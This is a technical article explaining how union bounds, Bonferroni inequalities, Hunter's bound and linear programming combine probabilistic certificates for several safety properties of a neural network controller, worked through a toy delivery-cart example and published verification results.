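# Union bounds for certifying several safety properties of a neural network at once

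## What does it mean to certify several safety properties of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to examples. Researchers have trained networks to steer aircraft away from collisions and to land rockets in simulation. Even if such a network scores well on test data, it may still do something dangerous on an input nobody tried. Certifying a safety property means establishing a mathematical guarantee about the network's outputs.

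A controller usually has to satisfy several safety properties, but guarantees often cover only one property each. The union bound combines these guarantees, since the probability that at least one property fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. For example, if two properties each fail with probability at most 1%, both hold with probability at least 98%. The bound holds regardless of how the failures are related.

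### A small example

Much of the work on certification concerns feedforward networks with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. The input, a list of numbers x, passes through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b and replaces every negative entry with zero (the last step is the ReLU). The output layer multiplies and adds but leaves negative numbers alone. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, give equations of this form, here for n hidden layers:

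z₀ = x
zₖ₊₁ = max(0, Wₖzₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, n − 1
f(x) = Wₙzₙ + bₙ

Take an invented controller for a warehouse delivery cart. Its two inputs are the free distance ahead, x₁, and the speed, x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has one hidden layer with two ReLUs, and the output layer passes their values on unchanged:

brake = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
steering = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

When an obstacle is near, the cart brakes hard if it is moving fast and swerves hard if it is moving slowly.

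A property has the form "if the input lies in this region, the output must lie in that set". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the two halves a precondition and a postcondition. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition while the output breaks the postcondition. Suppose the cart has two properties:

- If the distance is at most 0.2 and the speed at least 0.6, the brake command must be at least 0.5.
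- If the speed is at least 0.6, the steering command must be at most 0.2, because a sharper turn would tip the load.

The controller violates both properties. At distance 0.15 and speed 0.6, its brake command of 0.45 is too low and its steering command of 0.25 is too high.

The violation event of a property is the set of all inputs on which it fails. Its probability depends on an input distribution, the probability distribution from which the inputs are assumed to come. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write the violation probability as an integral:

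q = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx

Here p is the density of the input distribution, s(x) is a score that is at least zero exactly when x violates the property, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If all combinations of distance and speed are equally likely, the integral is the area of the region where the property fails. The braking property fails on a triangle of area 0.005, so q is 0.5%. The steering property fails on a triangle of area 0.02, so q is 2%. By the union bound, both properties hold with probability at least 97.5%.

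Both percentages refer to all the inputs the cart can receive. A tool that checked only the region where the braking rule applies, which holds 8% of the inputs, would report a failure rate of 6.25%. Multiplying that rate by 8% converts it to 0.5% of all inputs, which can then be added to other rates measured over all inputs.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in its region. For example, the cart's brake command never exceeds 1 because x₂ − x₁ cannot exceed 1. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved such properties for networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, including that the networks they tested never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead.

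A proven limit on the violation probability q is a weaker guarantee, because some inputs may still fail. It consists of a number u and a proof that q ≤ u under the stated input distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) computes such limits by dividing the input space into boxes. When the program proves that a whole box is safe or unsafe, it adds the box's probability to a safe total or an unsafe total. The unsafe total is a lower limit on q, and one minus the safe total is an upper limit. For one property of an ACAS Xu network, with uniformly distributed inputs, the program showed that q was between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The exact value is 1.43%, which another tool took almost nine hours to compute.

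A statistical limit comes from testing. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs independently from the input distribution and finds no violation. A property with a violation probability above 0.1% would pass that test less than 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. The tester can therefore state the limit u = 0.1% with 95% confidence, which means that over repeated random draws of 3,000 inputs, this procedure gives a false limit at most 5% of the time.

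The limit stays above zero however many tests pass, although a single failed test proves that the property does not hold everywhere. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faults. By the calculation above, 1.5 million independent passes would support a limit of about two in a million at 95% confidence.

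A statistical limit gives up certainty, but it isn't always faster to compute than a proven one. On the ACAS Xu network just mentioned, a tool working at 99.9% confidence produced a limit of 3.61% after 65 seconds, while Boetius and colleagues had a proven limit of 2.26% after a minute. That network has only five inputs, though, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Testing only requires running the network, and Webb and colleagues offer their sampling method for networks too large for formal proofs.

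### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every proof and every counterexample it returns is genuine. It is complete if, for any network, it returns one or the other in finite time.

Bound propagation computes limits on the output by passing limits on the input through the layers. For the cart, x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, so x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, and the brake command therefore lies between 0 and 1.

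This is sound but not complete, because the limits are often too wide to decide the question. Branch and bound splits the inputs into parts, bounds each part, and splits again wherever the answer is still open. At speeds of 0.6 or more, the limits on the cart's steering command are 0 and 0.4, which leaves the rule about 0.2 undecided. On the half with x₁ ≥ 0.5 the command is always zero, so only the other half needs more work.

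Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools again combined these two techniques.

Verification that finishes in finite time can still take very long. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and a solver that treats each ReLU as either on or off may have to check 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. In one set of 60,000 queries about image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, the verifier failed to resolve 2,994 within the limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

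A sound method can also give wrong answers in practice, because proofs often treat the network as a function of real numbers, while computers round those numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored and corrected for the rounding error in their solver, but say this does not guarantee soundness. Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors in their probability calculations to later work. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner was among them, with one such answer. In this field, "proven" therefore means proven on the assumption that rounding and software bugs did not affect the result, unless a tool deals with them explicitly.

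### When the sum matters

A union bound is unnecessary if a tool has proved every property for every input in its region. Each violation event is then empty, so all the properties hold together regardless of the input distribution. The bound matters only when some violation or doubt remains, such as the 5% in the tester's statement or a set of inputs that the verifier could not settle in time.

Violations remain in practice. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to one ACAS Xu property in 35 networks, though the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The winner of the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and 1,182 of its answers were counterexamples. That share is not a failure rate for networks in use, since some of the benchmarks contain counterexamples by design. Webb and colleagues consider a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving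 car. Training one that never errs is almost certainly infeasible, so a yes-or-no verdict would always be "no" and would not help a manufacturer decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. They argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, and that it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below that level.

Noise is another reason to accept a violation probability above zero. Engineers often model sensor errors with a Gaussian distribution, which allows errors of any size. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* that methods that compute the range of outputs can hardly handle such unbounded inputs. If a large enough error can push the output out of the safe set, the violation probability is positive, and one can only certify that it is small.

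Fazlyab and colleagues choose an ellipsoid that contains the noisy input with probability at least p, then try to prove that every input inside it is safe. If the proof succeeds, the network is safe with probability at least p. The size of the ellipsoid depends on what is known about the noise. For a two-dimensional input and p = 99%, their formulas give an ellipsoid that reaches about 3 standard deviations from the mean if the noise is Gaussian. If only the mean and covariance are known, the ellipsoid has to reach about 14 standard deviations, which makes the proof much harder.

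### Random inputs and chosen inputs

A violation probability applies to inputs drawn at random, not to inputs chosen by an adversary. Someone who knows the cart's weakness can arrange for it to meet an obstacle at distance 0.15 and speed 0.6, and both properties then fail with certainty, however small their violation probabilities were. Protecting against an adversary requires proving that the properties hold for every input the adversary can produce.

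Researchers often measure robustness by the smallest change to an input that makes the network fail. Webb and colleagues object that this distance conveys little about how common failures are. A network can have a tiny failure region right beside a typical input, or a huge one far away from it.

A probabilistic certificate also depends on the assumed input distribution being right. Suppose the cart's speed is in fact uniformly distributed between 0.6 and 0.7. The probability of violating the braking property then rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the probability of violating the steering property rises from 2% to 15%, although the network hasn't changed. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. This is probably the weakest point of most probabilistic certificates, and combining properties in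 a better way doesn't fix it.

### Several conditions inside one property

The same sum also appears within a single property. A linear inequality on the outputs, such as "brake at least 0.5", defines a half-space, the set of outputs that satisfy it. Li and colleagues define a property by k such inequalities, Cy ≥ a, where y is the output and all k must hold. The safe set is then a polyhedron, the intersection of k half-spaces. An output is outside the polyhedron if it violates at least one inequality, so the violation event is the union of k events, one for each inequality, and the sum of their probabilities is an upper bound on q.

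One could rewrite the cart's rules this way, as a single property: if the distance is at most 0.2 and the speed is at least 0.6, the brake command must be at least 0.5 and the steering command at most 0.2. The two conditions fail with probabilities 0.5% and 2%, as the two properties did, so the bound is again 97.5%. However, conditions within one property share an input region, while separate properties can each have their own.

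Adding violation probabilities is appropriate only when all the conditions must hold. In a rocket-landing benchmark that Li and colleagues use, the network must respond to a dangerous tilt by setting either the main engine's angle or the side thrusters in the correct direction. This property fails only if both conditions fail at once, so its violation probability is no larger than the smaller of the two conditions' violation probabilities. Adding them would overstate the risk.

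## How does the union bound combine separate guarantees, and when is it exact?

Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the violation events of n properties and q₁, …, qₙ their probabilities. All the properties hold on an input exactly when the input lies in none of these sets. By De Morgan's law, the complement of a union is the intersection of the complements, so

P(all hold) = 1 − P(V₁ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ).

The probability of a union is at most the sum of the probabilities, a fact known as subadditivity. To see why, build the union one set at a time. V₁ contributes q₁. V₂ adds only the inputs that V₁ does not already contain, so it contributes at most q₂. The same goes for every later set. Therefore

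P(all hold) ≥ 1 − (q₁ + … + qₙ).

In practice the exact violation probabilities are rarely available. A verifier supplies a certified bound uᵢ for each property, with qᵢ ≤ uᵢ. Putting uᵢ in place of qᵢ can only increase the sum, so the inequality survives:

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − Σq ≥ 1 − Σu.

The joint certificate is 1 − Σu, where the certified bounds u can come from different tools. A property that a verifier has proved for every input adds zero to the sum, and one that branch and bound has only partly settled adds its upper limit. A limit from random testing has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances also add up.

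The union bound does not require the violations to be independent. This is useful for neural networks because the same weights produce all the outputs, so there is rarely a good reason to think one property fails independently of another.

Control engineers often use the union bound in reverse, starting with a limit ξ on the probability that any constraint fails and dividing it into shares, one per constraint. As *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) explains, if each constraint fails with probability at most its share and the shares add up to at most ξ, then the overall limit is met. Priore and Oishi (2023), in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems*, apply this to a spacecraft docking with another. Their spacecraft must satisfy 32 linear inequalities over five time steps with a probability of at least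 85%, so an optimiser divides the remaining 15% among them. An equal division would give each about 0.47%.

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) reports that most people choose equal shares, because optimising the shares together with everything else is generally intractable. Certifying a finished network doesn't require choosing shares in advance, because its violation probabilities are already fixed. One can add up the limits the verifier has found and use further computing time on the largest.

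### A common input distribution

All the probabilities in the sum must refer to the same input distribution. Suppose an engineer adds the delivery cart's 0.5% probability of a braking violation, which assumes that all speeds are equally likely, to its 15% probability of a steering violation, which assumes speeds between 0.6 and 0.7. The sum is 15.5%, but at speeds between 0.6 and 0.7 the cart violates at least one property with probability 17.5%, so 15.5% is not a valid upper limit. The probability of a braking violation at those speeds is 5%, which gives a valid limit of 5% + 15% = 20%.

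Software may not catch this mistake. Boetius and colleagues define their verification problems so that each probability can have its own input distribution. This makes the method more general, but the user has to check that the distributions match before adding the probabilities.

### Rates measured inside a region

The most common mismatch comes from tools that measure failures only inside a property's own input region. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define the violation rate in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* as the fraction of inputs meeting the precondition that violate the property. For a small example network, they count 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, a rate of 87.7%. They interpret this as the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the region violates the property. The 1.43% that an exact tool computed for a property of an ACAS Xu network is also a violation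 rate.

Write v for the violation rate and R for the region. The property can fail only inside R, so

q = v × P(R).

Boetius and colleagues use the same relation, written as a quotient, to handle input regions that are not boxes. Their program can also compute bounds on P(R) when no formula is available. Multiplying an upper bound on v by an upper bound on P(R) gives a certified bound u that can go into the sum.

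This is how the cart's braking rate of 6.25% became 0.5% of all inputs. Its steering property has a rate of 5% in a region that holds 40% of the inputs, which gives 2% of all inputs. The two converted rates add up to 2.5%, while the raw rates add up to 11.25%. The larger sum is still a valid upper bound on the overall failure probability, because v is never smaller than q, but it is 4.5 times as large as it needs to be.

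The failure rate can exceed 11.25% in the situations where the rules matter, so reading that figure as a limit there would be more dangerous. When the obstacle is near and the cart is fast, so that the braking rule applies, the cart violates the steering property on 25% of inputs and at least one of the two properties on 28%. The steering rate of 5% is an average over a much larger region, most of which is harmless. A manufacturer who cares about a particular dangerous region should therefore use that region as the input distribution for every property.

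The multiplication also requires v to be measured under the distribution of the real inputs inside R, so a uniform rate is wrong if those inputs cluster in one part of the region. A cruder conversion is still possible if the density of the real inputs never exceeds M inside R, because q is then at most M × v × volume(R). For the cart at speeds between 0.6 and 0.7, the density is at most 10, which gives limits of 5% for braking and 20% for steering, compared with true values of 5% and 15%.

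### The best possible interval

Suppose the violation probabilities are known exactly, but nothing is known about how the violations overlap. Then

max(0, 1 − Σq) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ 1 − max q.

The probability that all the properties hold together is at most the probability that the least reliable one holds. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) traces the upper and lower limits to George Boole, who published a book on the subject in 1854. Maurice Fréchet later showed that these limits cannot be improved, and Carlo Bonferroni extended Boole's inequality to sums that include the probabilities of overlaps.

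A proof that the limits are best possible needs an arrangement of events that attains each end. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, builds such arrangements on the interval from 0 to 1. Imagine that the input is a random point on this interval and that each violation event is a segment whose length is its probability. Take three events with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1:

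- **Lower end.** Lay the segments end to end. They cover the interval from 0 to 0.6, so all three properties hold with probability 0.4, which is 1 − Σq. If the lengths add up to 1 or more, let any segment that runs past 1 continue from 0. The segments then cover the whole interval, and the probability that all the properties hold is zero.
- **Upper end.** Start every segment at 0. The longest one contains the other two, so all three properties hold with probability 0.7, which is 1 − max q.

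Sliding the segments gradually from the first arrangement to the second produces every value in between, so no narrower interval follows from the individual probabilities alone.

For the cart, the interval runs from 97.5% to 98%. The true probability is 97.75%, because the two violation triangles overlap in a smaller triangle that holds 0.25% of the inputs.

Any real improvement on the union bound requires more information than the individual violation probabilities. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016), which deals with voltage limits in power grids, uses no such information. It subtracts from the sum the smallest possible probability that all n violations occur together, max(0, Σq − (n − 1)). When this correction is positive, the corrected sum is n − 1, which is at least 1 for two or more properties, so the bound gives no information. Measured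 probabilities of pairwise overlaps can help, although Kaski and colleagues prove that finding the best possible interval from them is NP-hard.

### How much the sum counts twice

The gap between the sum and the true failure probability has an exact formula. Let N be the number of properties that a random input violates. N is a sum of n terms, each equal to 1 if the corresponding property fails and 0 otherwise, so its average is

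E[N] = q₁ + … + qₙ.

At least one property fails when N is 1 or more. The quantity min(N, 1) equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so

P(at least one fails) = E[min(N, 1)].

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the double counting:

Σq − P(at least one fails) = E[N − min(N, 1)] = E[max(N − 1, 0)].

An input that violates three properties appears three times in the sum but only once in the union, so it makes the sum too large by twice its probability. For the cart, N equals 2 on 0.25% of the inputs, so the double counting is 0.25%.

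The union bound is exact if and only if the probability that an input violates two or more properties is zero. If that probability is at most r, the sum of the individual violation probabilities exceeds the probability of at least one violation by at most (n − 1) × r, where n is the number of properties. With ten properties and r = 0.01%, the sum is too large by at most 0.09 percentage points.

One can often tell without computing any probabilities that two properties never fail together. If their input regions don't overlap, no input can violate both. Their forbidden outputs may also exclude each other. For example, a brake command cannot be both below 0.5 and above 0.9, so the rules "at least 0.5" and "at most 0.9" never fail together. In both cases, the sum of the violation probabilities is exactly the probability that at least one property fails.

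The loss is greatest when one violation event contains the others. Suppose a network outputs its single input x unchanged, where x has a standard normal distribution, and the two properties are x ≥ −2 and x ≤ 2. Each fails with probability 0.0228, and they cannot fail together, so the sum of 0.0455 (added before rounding) is exact. Now suppose the properties are x ≤ 2 and x ≤ 2.1. They fail with probabilities 0.0228 and 0.0179, which add up to 0.0406. But any x above 2.1 is also above 2, so the probability that at least one property fails is only 0.0228.

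In the second case the rule x ≤ 2.1 is redundant, and deleting it makes the bound exact. The union bound depends on how the requirements are written, not only on what they require. Listing the same rule twice doubles its contribution to the sum, even though the network is no less safe, so it is worth removing every property that follows from another before computing the sum.

### Independence does not make the bound exact

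Some papers on control give the wrong condition for equality. Priore and Oishi write in a proof that "equality is only achieved when constraints are independent", and Priore, Bidram and Oishi (2022) use the same words in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems*. If two violations are independent and have positive probabilities q₁ and q₂, they occur together with positive probability q₁q₂. The sum q₁ + q₂ counts that probability twice, so the bound is not exact.

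The union bound is exact only when violations never coincide, which makes them strongly dependent, because one violation rules out the others. *Joint Chance Constraints in AC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) states the condition correctly: its tighter bound improves on Boole's inequality when the violation events are not disjoint. Geng and Xie also cite an earlier result that the bound can be conservative even when the constraints are independent and the risk is divided optimally among them. The mistake does not invalidate the two controllers' safety guarantees, which use only the inequality.

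Li and colleagues also confuse "independent" with "disjoint". Their verifier adds the probabilities of boxes that meet only at their edges. This is correct because the boxes do not overlap, but they justify it by calling the probabilities "independent".

The confusion may persist because it matters little when failures are rare. The table gives the probability that at least one of ten properties fails when each fails with probability q.

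| q | Violations never coincide (equals the union bound) | Independent violations | Violations always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009955 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0956 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.651 | 0.1 |

At q = 0.001, assuming independence lowers the calculated failure probability by only 0.000045, so there is little reason to assume it without proof.

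Even when failures are frequent, knowing that the violations are independent has a limited benefit. The probability that at least one occurs is then at least 1 − e^(−Σq), so the union bound, capped at 1, is at most about 1.58 times the true value. Knowing only that each pair of violations is independent helps even less. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) shows that this lowers the best upper limit by at most a quarter. The union bound can be too high by a large factor only when violations coincide much more often than they would if they were independent, as in the last column of the table.

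Assuming independence can also be unsafe. Suppose a robot has ten properties, one for each of ten equally likely directions from which an obstacle can approach, and its network fails on half the inputs in each direction. Each property is then violated with probability 0.05. No input belongs to two directions, so the violations never coincide, and the robot fails with probability 0.5. Multiplying the ten probabilities of success would give a failure probability of 0.401, which is too low. If the network failed on every input, each property would be violated with probability 0.1, and the same calculation would give a 34.9% probability of safety even though the robot would always fail.

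This example is plausible because safety rules often apply to separate situations. The product formula is a valid certificate only if someone has proved that the violations are independent, or at least that the properties hold together no less often than they would if the violations were independent.

### When the bound becomes vacuous

The joint certificate guarantees nothing once Σu reaches 1, because "safe with probability at least 0" is true of any network. If the n limits are equal, this happens at u = 1/n, which is 10% for ten properties and about 3.1% for the 32 conditions in the docking problem.

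A certificate can be too weak for its purpose long before that. To certify with the union bound that ten properties hold together with probability at least 99.9%, we need limits on their individual failure probabilities that average no more than 0.01%. Establishing a 0.01% limit for just one property at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent tests with no failures.

A vacuous union bound is not evidence that a network is unsafe. If ten properties each fail with probability 0.1 and always fail together, all ten hold with probability 0.9, but the union bound gives a lower bound of zero.

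Even then, the sum still supports a weaker guarantee. Whenever two or more properties fail, N is at least 2, so the average of N is at least twice the probability of that event:

P(two or more fail) ≤ Σq / 2.

For ten properties with q = 0.1, at least nine therefore hold with probability at least 50%. Salako derives the tightest limits of this kind for any number of tolerated failures, and 50% is the tightest here. The weaker guarantee is useful if the system can survive one violation, for example because a backup catches it, but not if a single violation can cause a crash.

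### Verifier looseness and double counting

The conservatism of a joint certificate is the gap between the true probability that all the properties hold and the certified value 1 − Σu. It splits into two parts:

P(all hold) − (1 − Σu) = Σ(u − q) + E[max(N − 1, 0)].

The gap between the certified and true probabilities that all properties hold has two parts. The first is verifier looseness, the amount by which the certified bounds exceed the true violation probabilities. The second is double counting of cases that violate more than one property. Suppose a verifier certifies that the cart violates its two properties with probabilities of at most 0.8% and 2.3%. The union bound then guarantees that both hold with probability at least 96.9%, while the true probability is 97.75%. Of the 0.85 percentage point gap, 0.6 comes from verifier looseness and 0.25 from double counting.

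More computing time reduces only the looseness. For the ACAS Xu property with a true rate of 1.43%, the looseness fell from 1.49 percentage points after ten seconds to 0.32 after an hour. Boetius and colleagues prove that their lower and upper limits converge to the true value if inputs on the border between safe and unsafe have probability zero and the program splits the boxes suitably. Li and colleagues' verifier stops when the probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold ε. If it runs separately on n properties, the total looseness is therefore less than n × ε, so the user has to choose ε with the number of properties in mind.

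Part of the looseness can come from counting the same inputs repeatedly. For Gaussian inputs, Li and colleagues start from a large bounded set that holds, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. The inputs outside this set stay undecided. If ten separate runs all leave out the same 0.001%, the sum of the ten limits includes it ten times. Any box near the safety border of several properties is also counted repeatedly.

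Running the verifier longer does not remove the double counting. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that splitting a joint constraint with Bonferroni's inequality tends to be quite conservative in practice, even with the best choice of shares. That finding comes from optimisation problems and may not carry over to neural networks. How conservative the bound is depends on how often violations coincide, and safety rules for separate situations may have almost no double counting.

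If a verifier proves a lower limit ℓ on each violation probability as well as the upper limit u, the lower limits can help to decide what to do about an inadequate certificate. The union bound can never certify more than 1 − Σℓ, however long the verifier runs. No method can certify more than 1 − max ℓ, because the network's probability of satisfying every property is no higher than that.

Suppose each of ten violation probabilities lies between 0.2% and 0.5%. The union bound currently certifies 95%. Tighter estimates could raise that to at most 98%, and no method can certify more than 99.8%. If the requirement is 97%, running the verifier for longer may be enough. If it is 99%, the union bound cannot certify it, but a method that accounts for overlapping violations might. If it is 99.9%, the network does not meet the requirement and has to be changed.

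## How much does information about overlapping violations improve the bound?

The union bound counts an input once for every property it violates. Correcting for this requires knowing how often properties fail together. Each pair of properties i and j has an overlap qᵢⱼ, the probability that an input violates both, so ten properties have 45 overlaps.

For two properties, the overlap settles the matter, because P(V₁ ∪ V₂) = q₁ + q₂ − q₁₂.

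With three or more properties, subtracting every pairwise overlap removes too much. An input that violates three properties appears three times in the sum of the violation probabilities and once in each of three overlaps, so after the subtraction it counts zero times.

### The Bonferroni inequalities

Let S₁ be the sum of the violation probabilities, S₂ the sum of all the overlaps, S₃ the sum of the probabilities that three given properties fail together, and so on. The inclusion–exclusion formula is exact:

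P(at least one fails) = S₁ − S₂ + S₃ − … ± Sₙ

Breaking off the sum after an added term gives an upper limit, and breaking it off after a subtracted term gives a lower limit. These are the Bonferroni inequalities. The first three are:

P(at least one fails) ≤ S₁
P(at least one fails) ≥ S₁ − S₂
P(at least one fails) ≤ S₁ − S₂ + S₃

A joint certificate needs an upper limit on the failure probability, and S₁ − S₂ is only a lower limit. Adding S₃ gives an upper limit again, but it can be worse than the union bound, S₁. For the ten properties from the previous section, which each fail with probability 0.1 and always fail together, S₁ = 1, S₂ = 4.5 and S₃ = 12. The lower limit is then −3.5 and the new upper limit is 8.5, while the true value is 0.1. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017) uses the fact that S₁ − S₂ can be negative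 to prove that it is not the best lower limit obtainable from S₁ and S₂.

### Hunter's bound

D. Hunter published a better upper limit in 1976. Draw each property as a point and join pairs of points with lines until there is exactly one route between any two points. The result is a spanning tree, which has n − 1 lines for n properties. Hunter's bound subtracts only the overlaps along these lines:

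P(at least one fails) ≤ Σqᵢ − Σqᵢⱼ (the second sum runs over the lines of the tree)

To prove the inequality, suppose an input violates k properties, with k at least 1. A tree has no loops, so at most k − 1 of its lines join two of those k points. The right-hand side counts the input k times and subtracts it at most k − 1 times, which leaves at least 1. An input that violates no properties contributes zero. Averaging over the input distribution gives the inequality.

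Any spanning tree gives a valid bound, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest one. Kruskal's algorithm finds this tree by going through the overlaps from largest to smallest and keeping each one unless it would close a loop. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) recommends this method for computing a robot's collision risk.

Consider three properties A, B and C that each fail with probability 0.02. A and B fail together with probability 0.015, and each of the other two pairs fails together with probability 0.01. The union bound gives 0.06. Kruskal's algorithm keeps the line from A to B and the line from A to C, then rejects the line from B to C because it would close a loop. Hunter's bound is therefore 0.06 − 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.035, and the certified probability that all three properties hold rises from 94% to 96.5%.

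For the ten properties that always fail together, the tree has nine lines, each with an overlap of 0.1. Hunter's bound subtracts these overlaps from the vacuous union bound of 1, which gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the exact probability that at least one property fails.

Someone who knows only the total S₂ can still subtract 2S₂/n from the union bound. Yang and colleagues also derive the resulting upper bound, which is 0.0367 in the example. It equals the average of Hunter's bound over all possible trees, so the best tree always gives a bound at least as tight.

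### Proving a lower limit on an overlap

Hunter's bound adds violation probabilities and subtracts overlaps, so the two need limits in opposite directions. A safe certificate uses an upper limit uᵢ on each violation probability and a lower limit ℓᵢⱼ on each overlap in the tree:

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − Σuᵢ + Σℓᵢⱼ

Suppose a verifier shows that the overlap of A and B lies between 0.012 and 0.018, and that of A and C between 0.007 and 0.013. Subtracting the lower ends gives a valid upper bound on the failure probability, 0.06 − 0.019 = 0.041. Subtracting the upper ends would give 0.029, which is too low because the failure probability is at least 0.030, as the next part of this section shows. An estimated overlap that is too high can also make the bound invalid.

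A verifier can treat an overlap as the probability of violating a new property, which holds if the output meets at least one of the two requirements whenever the input lies in both regions. An input violates this property exactly when it violates both original properties. The rocket-landing property described earlier has the same form. In the program of Boetius and colleagues, the unsafe total for the new property is the lower limit ℓᵢⱼ.

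For the delivery cart, a single box accounts for half of the 0.25% overlap. It covers distances from 0.125 to 0.175 and speeds from 0.6 to 0.625. In this box, x₂ − x₁ lies between 0.425 and 0.5, so the brake command is too low. The steering command lies between 0.2 and 0.275, so it is too high. Both violations occur everywhere in the box except at two corner points, which have probability zero. The box holds 0.125% of the inputs, which raises the certificate from 97.5% to 97.625%. The true value is 97.75%.

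A positive lower limit ℓ therefore requires proof that the network fails on some inputs. If a certified bound u comes mostly from inputs that the verifier could not decide, there may be no violations to overlap, and ℓ stays at zero.

The verifier can avoid this problem if it stores its boxes. For each property, the boxes not proved safe form a set that contains every violation, and the probability of this set is the certified bound u. Hunter's bound applies to these sets too, and their overlaps can be computed from the boxes without proving anything more about the network. If ten runs all leave out the same 0.001% of the inputs, Hunter's bound counts that 0.001% once instead of ten times. However, the verifier could also measure the union of these sets, which is a way of verifying the whole conjunction directly.

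### The best limit that pairs allow

The information used in Hunter's bound sometimes allows a tighter bound. Kaski and colleagues credit the general method for finding the best one to Theodore Hailperin, who published it in 1965. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximising or minimising a sum subject to linear equations and inequalities.

Each input violates some set T of properties, which may be empty. With n properties there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Let x_T be the unknown probability that an input violates exactly the properties in T and no others. These unknowns have to satisfy four conditions:

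- Every x_T is at least 0.
- All the x_T add up to 1.
- For each property i, the x_T of all sets that contain i add up to qᵢ.
- For each pair i and j, the x_T of all sets that contain both add up to qᵢⱼ.

The probability that at least one property fails is 1 minus x_T for the empty set. Minimising and maximising this probability gives the narrowest valid interval, because for each end there is a full list of probabilities that fits the data and attains it.

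For the three properties above, one can solve the program by hand. Let t be the probability that all three fail together. By inclusion–exclusion, the failure probability is 0.06 − 0.035 + t = 0.025 + t. The probability that only A fails is 0.02 − 0.015 − 0.01 + t = t − 0.005, which cannot be negative, so t is at least 0.005. It also cannot exceed the smallest overlap, 0.01. The failure probability therefore lies between 0.030 and 0.035. The table shows a solution at each endpoint.

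| Properties that fail | Probability at the lower end | Probability at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| A and B only | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| A and C only | 0.005 | 0 |
| B and C only | 0.005 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0.005 |
| B only | 0 | 0.005 |
| C only | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| None | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| **At least one** | **0.030** | **0.035** |

The single probabilities alone would give an interval of 0.02 to 0.06 at best. Including the overlaps reduces the width from 0.04 to 0.005, and Hunter's bound already gives the upper end of this narrower interval.

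Hunter's bound is also the best possible in some larger cases. *Optimality conditions for Hunter's bound* proves this when the only known overlaps are those along a tree, and *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* proves it when the violations are pairwise independent.

Hunter's bound can exceed the true failure probability when there are four properties. For example, four properties could form a ring in which each fails with probability 0.02, each pair of neighbours fails together with probability 0.01, and opposite properties never fail together. Any three properties include an opposite pair, so three can never fail at once. The probability that at least one fails is therefore exactly S₁ − S₂ = 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04. A spanning tree has three edges, so Hunter's bound subtracts only three of the four overlaps and gives 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05.

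The linear program does better here because it uses an upper limit of zero on two of the overlaps. Every bound from the program corresponds to a set of weights on the violations and overlaps, chosen so that the weighted count is at least 1 for any input that violates something and at least 0 for any other. Hunter's bound gives each violation weight 1 and each overlap in the tree weight −1. An overlap with a negative weight needs a certified lower limit, and one with a positive weight needs a certified upper limit. In the ring, the opposite pairs have weight 1. An upper limit of zero often takes no extra work to certify, since it holds whenever two input regions don't meet.

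Certified limits enter the program as inequalities that replace the equations. *Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents a function for the statistics language R that solves such programs and accepts inequalities.

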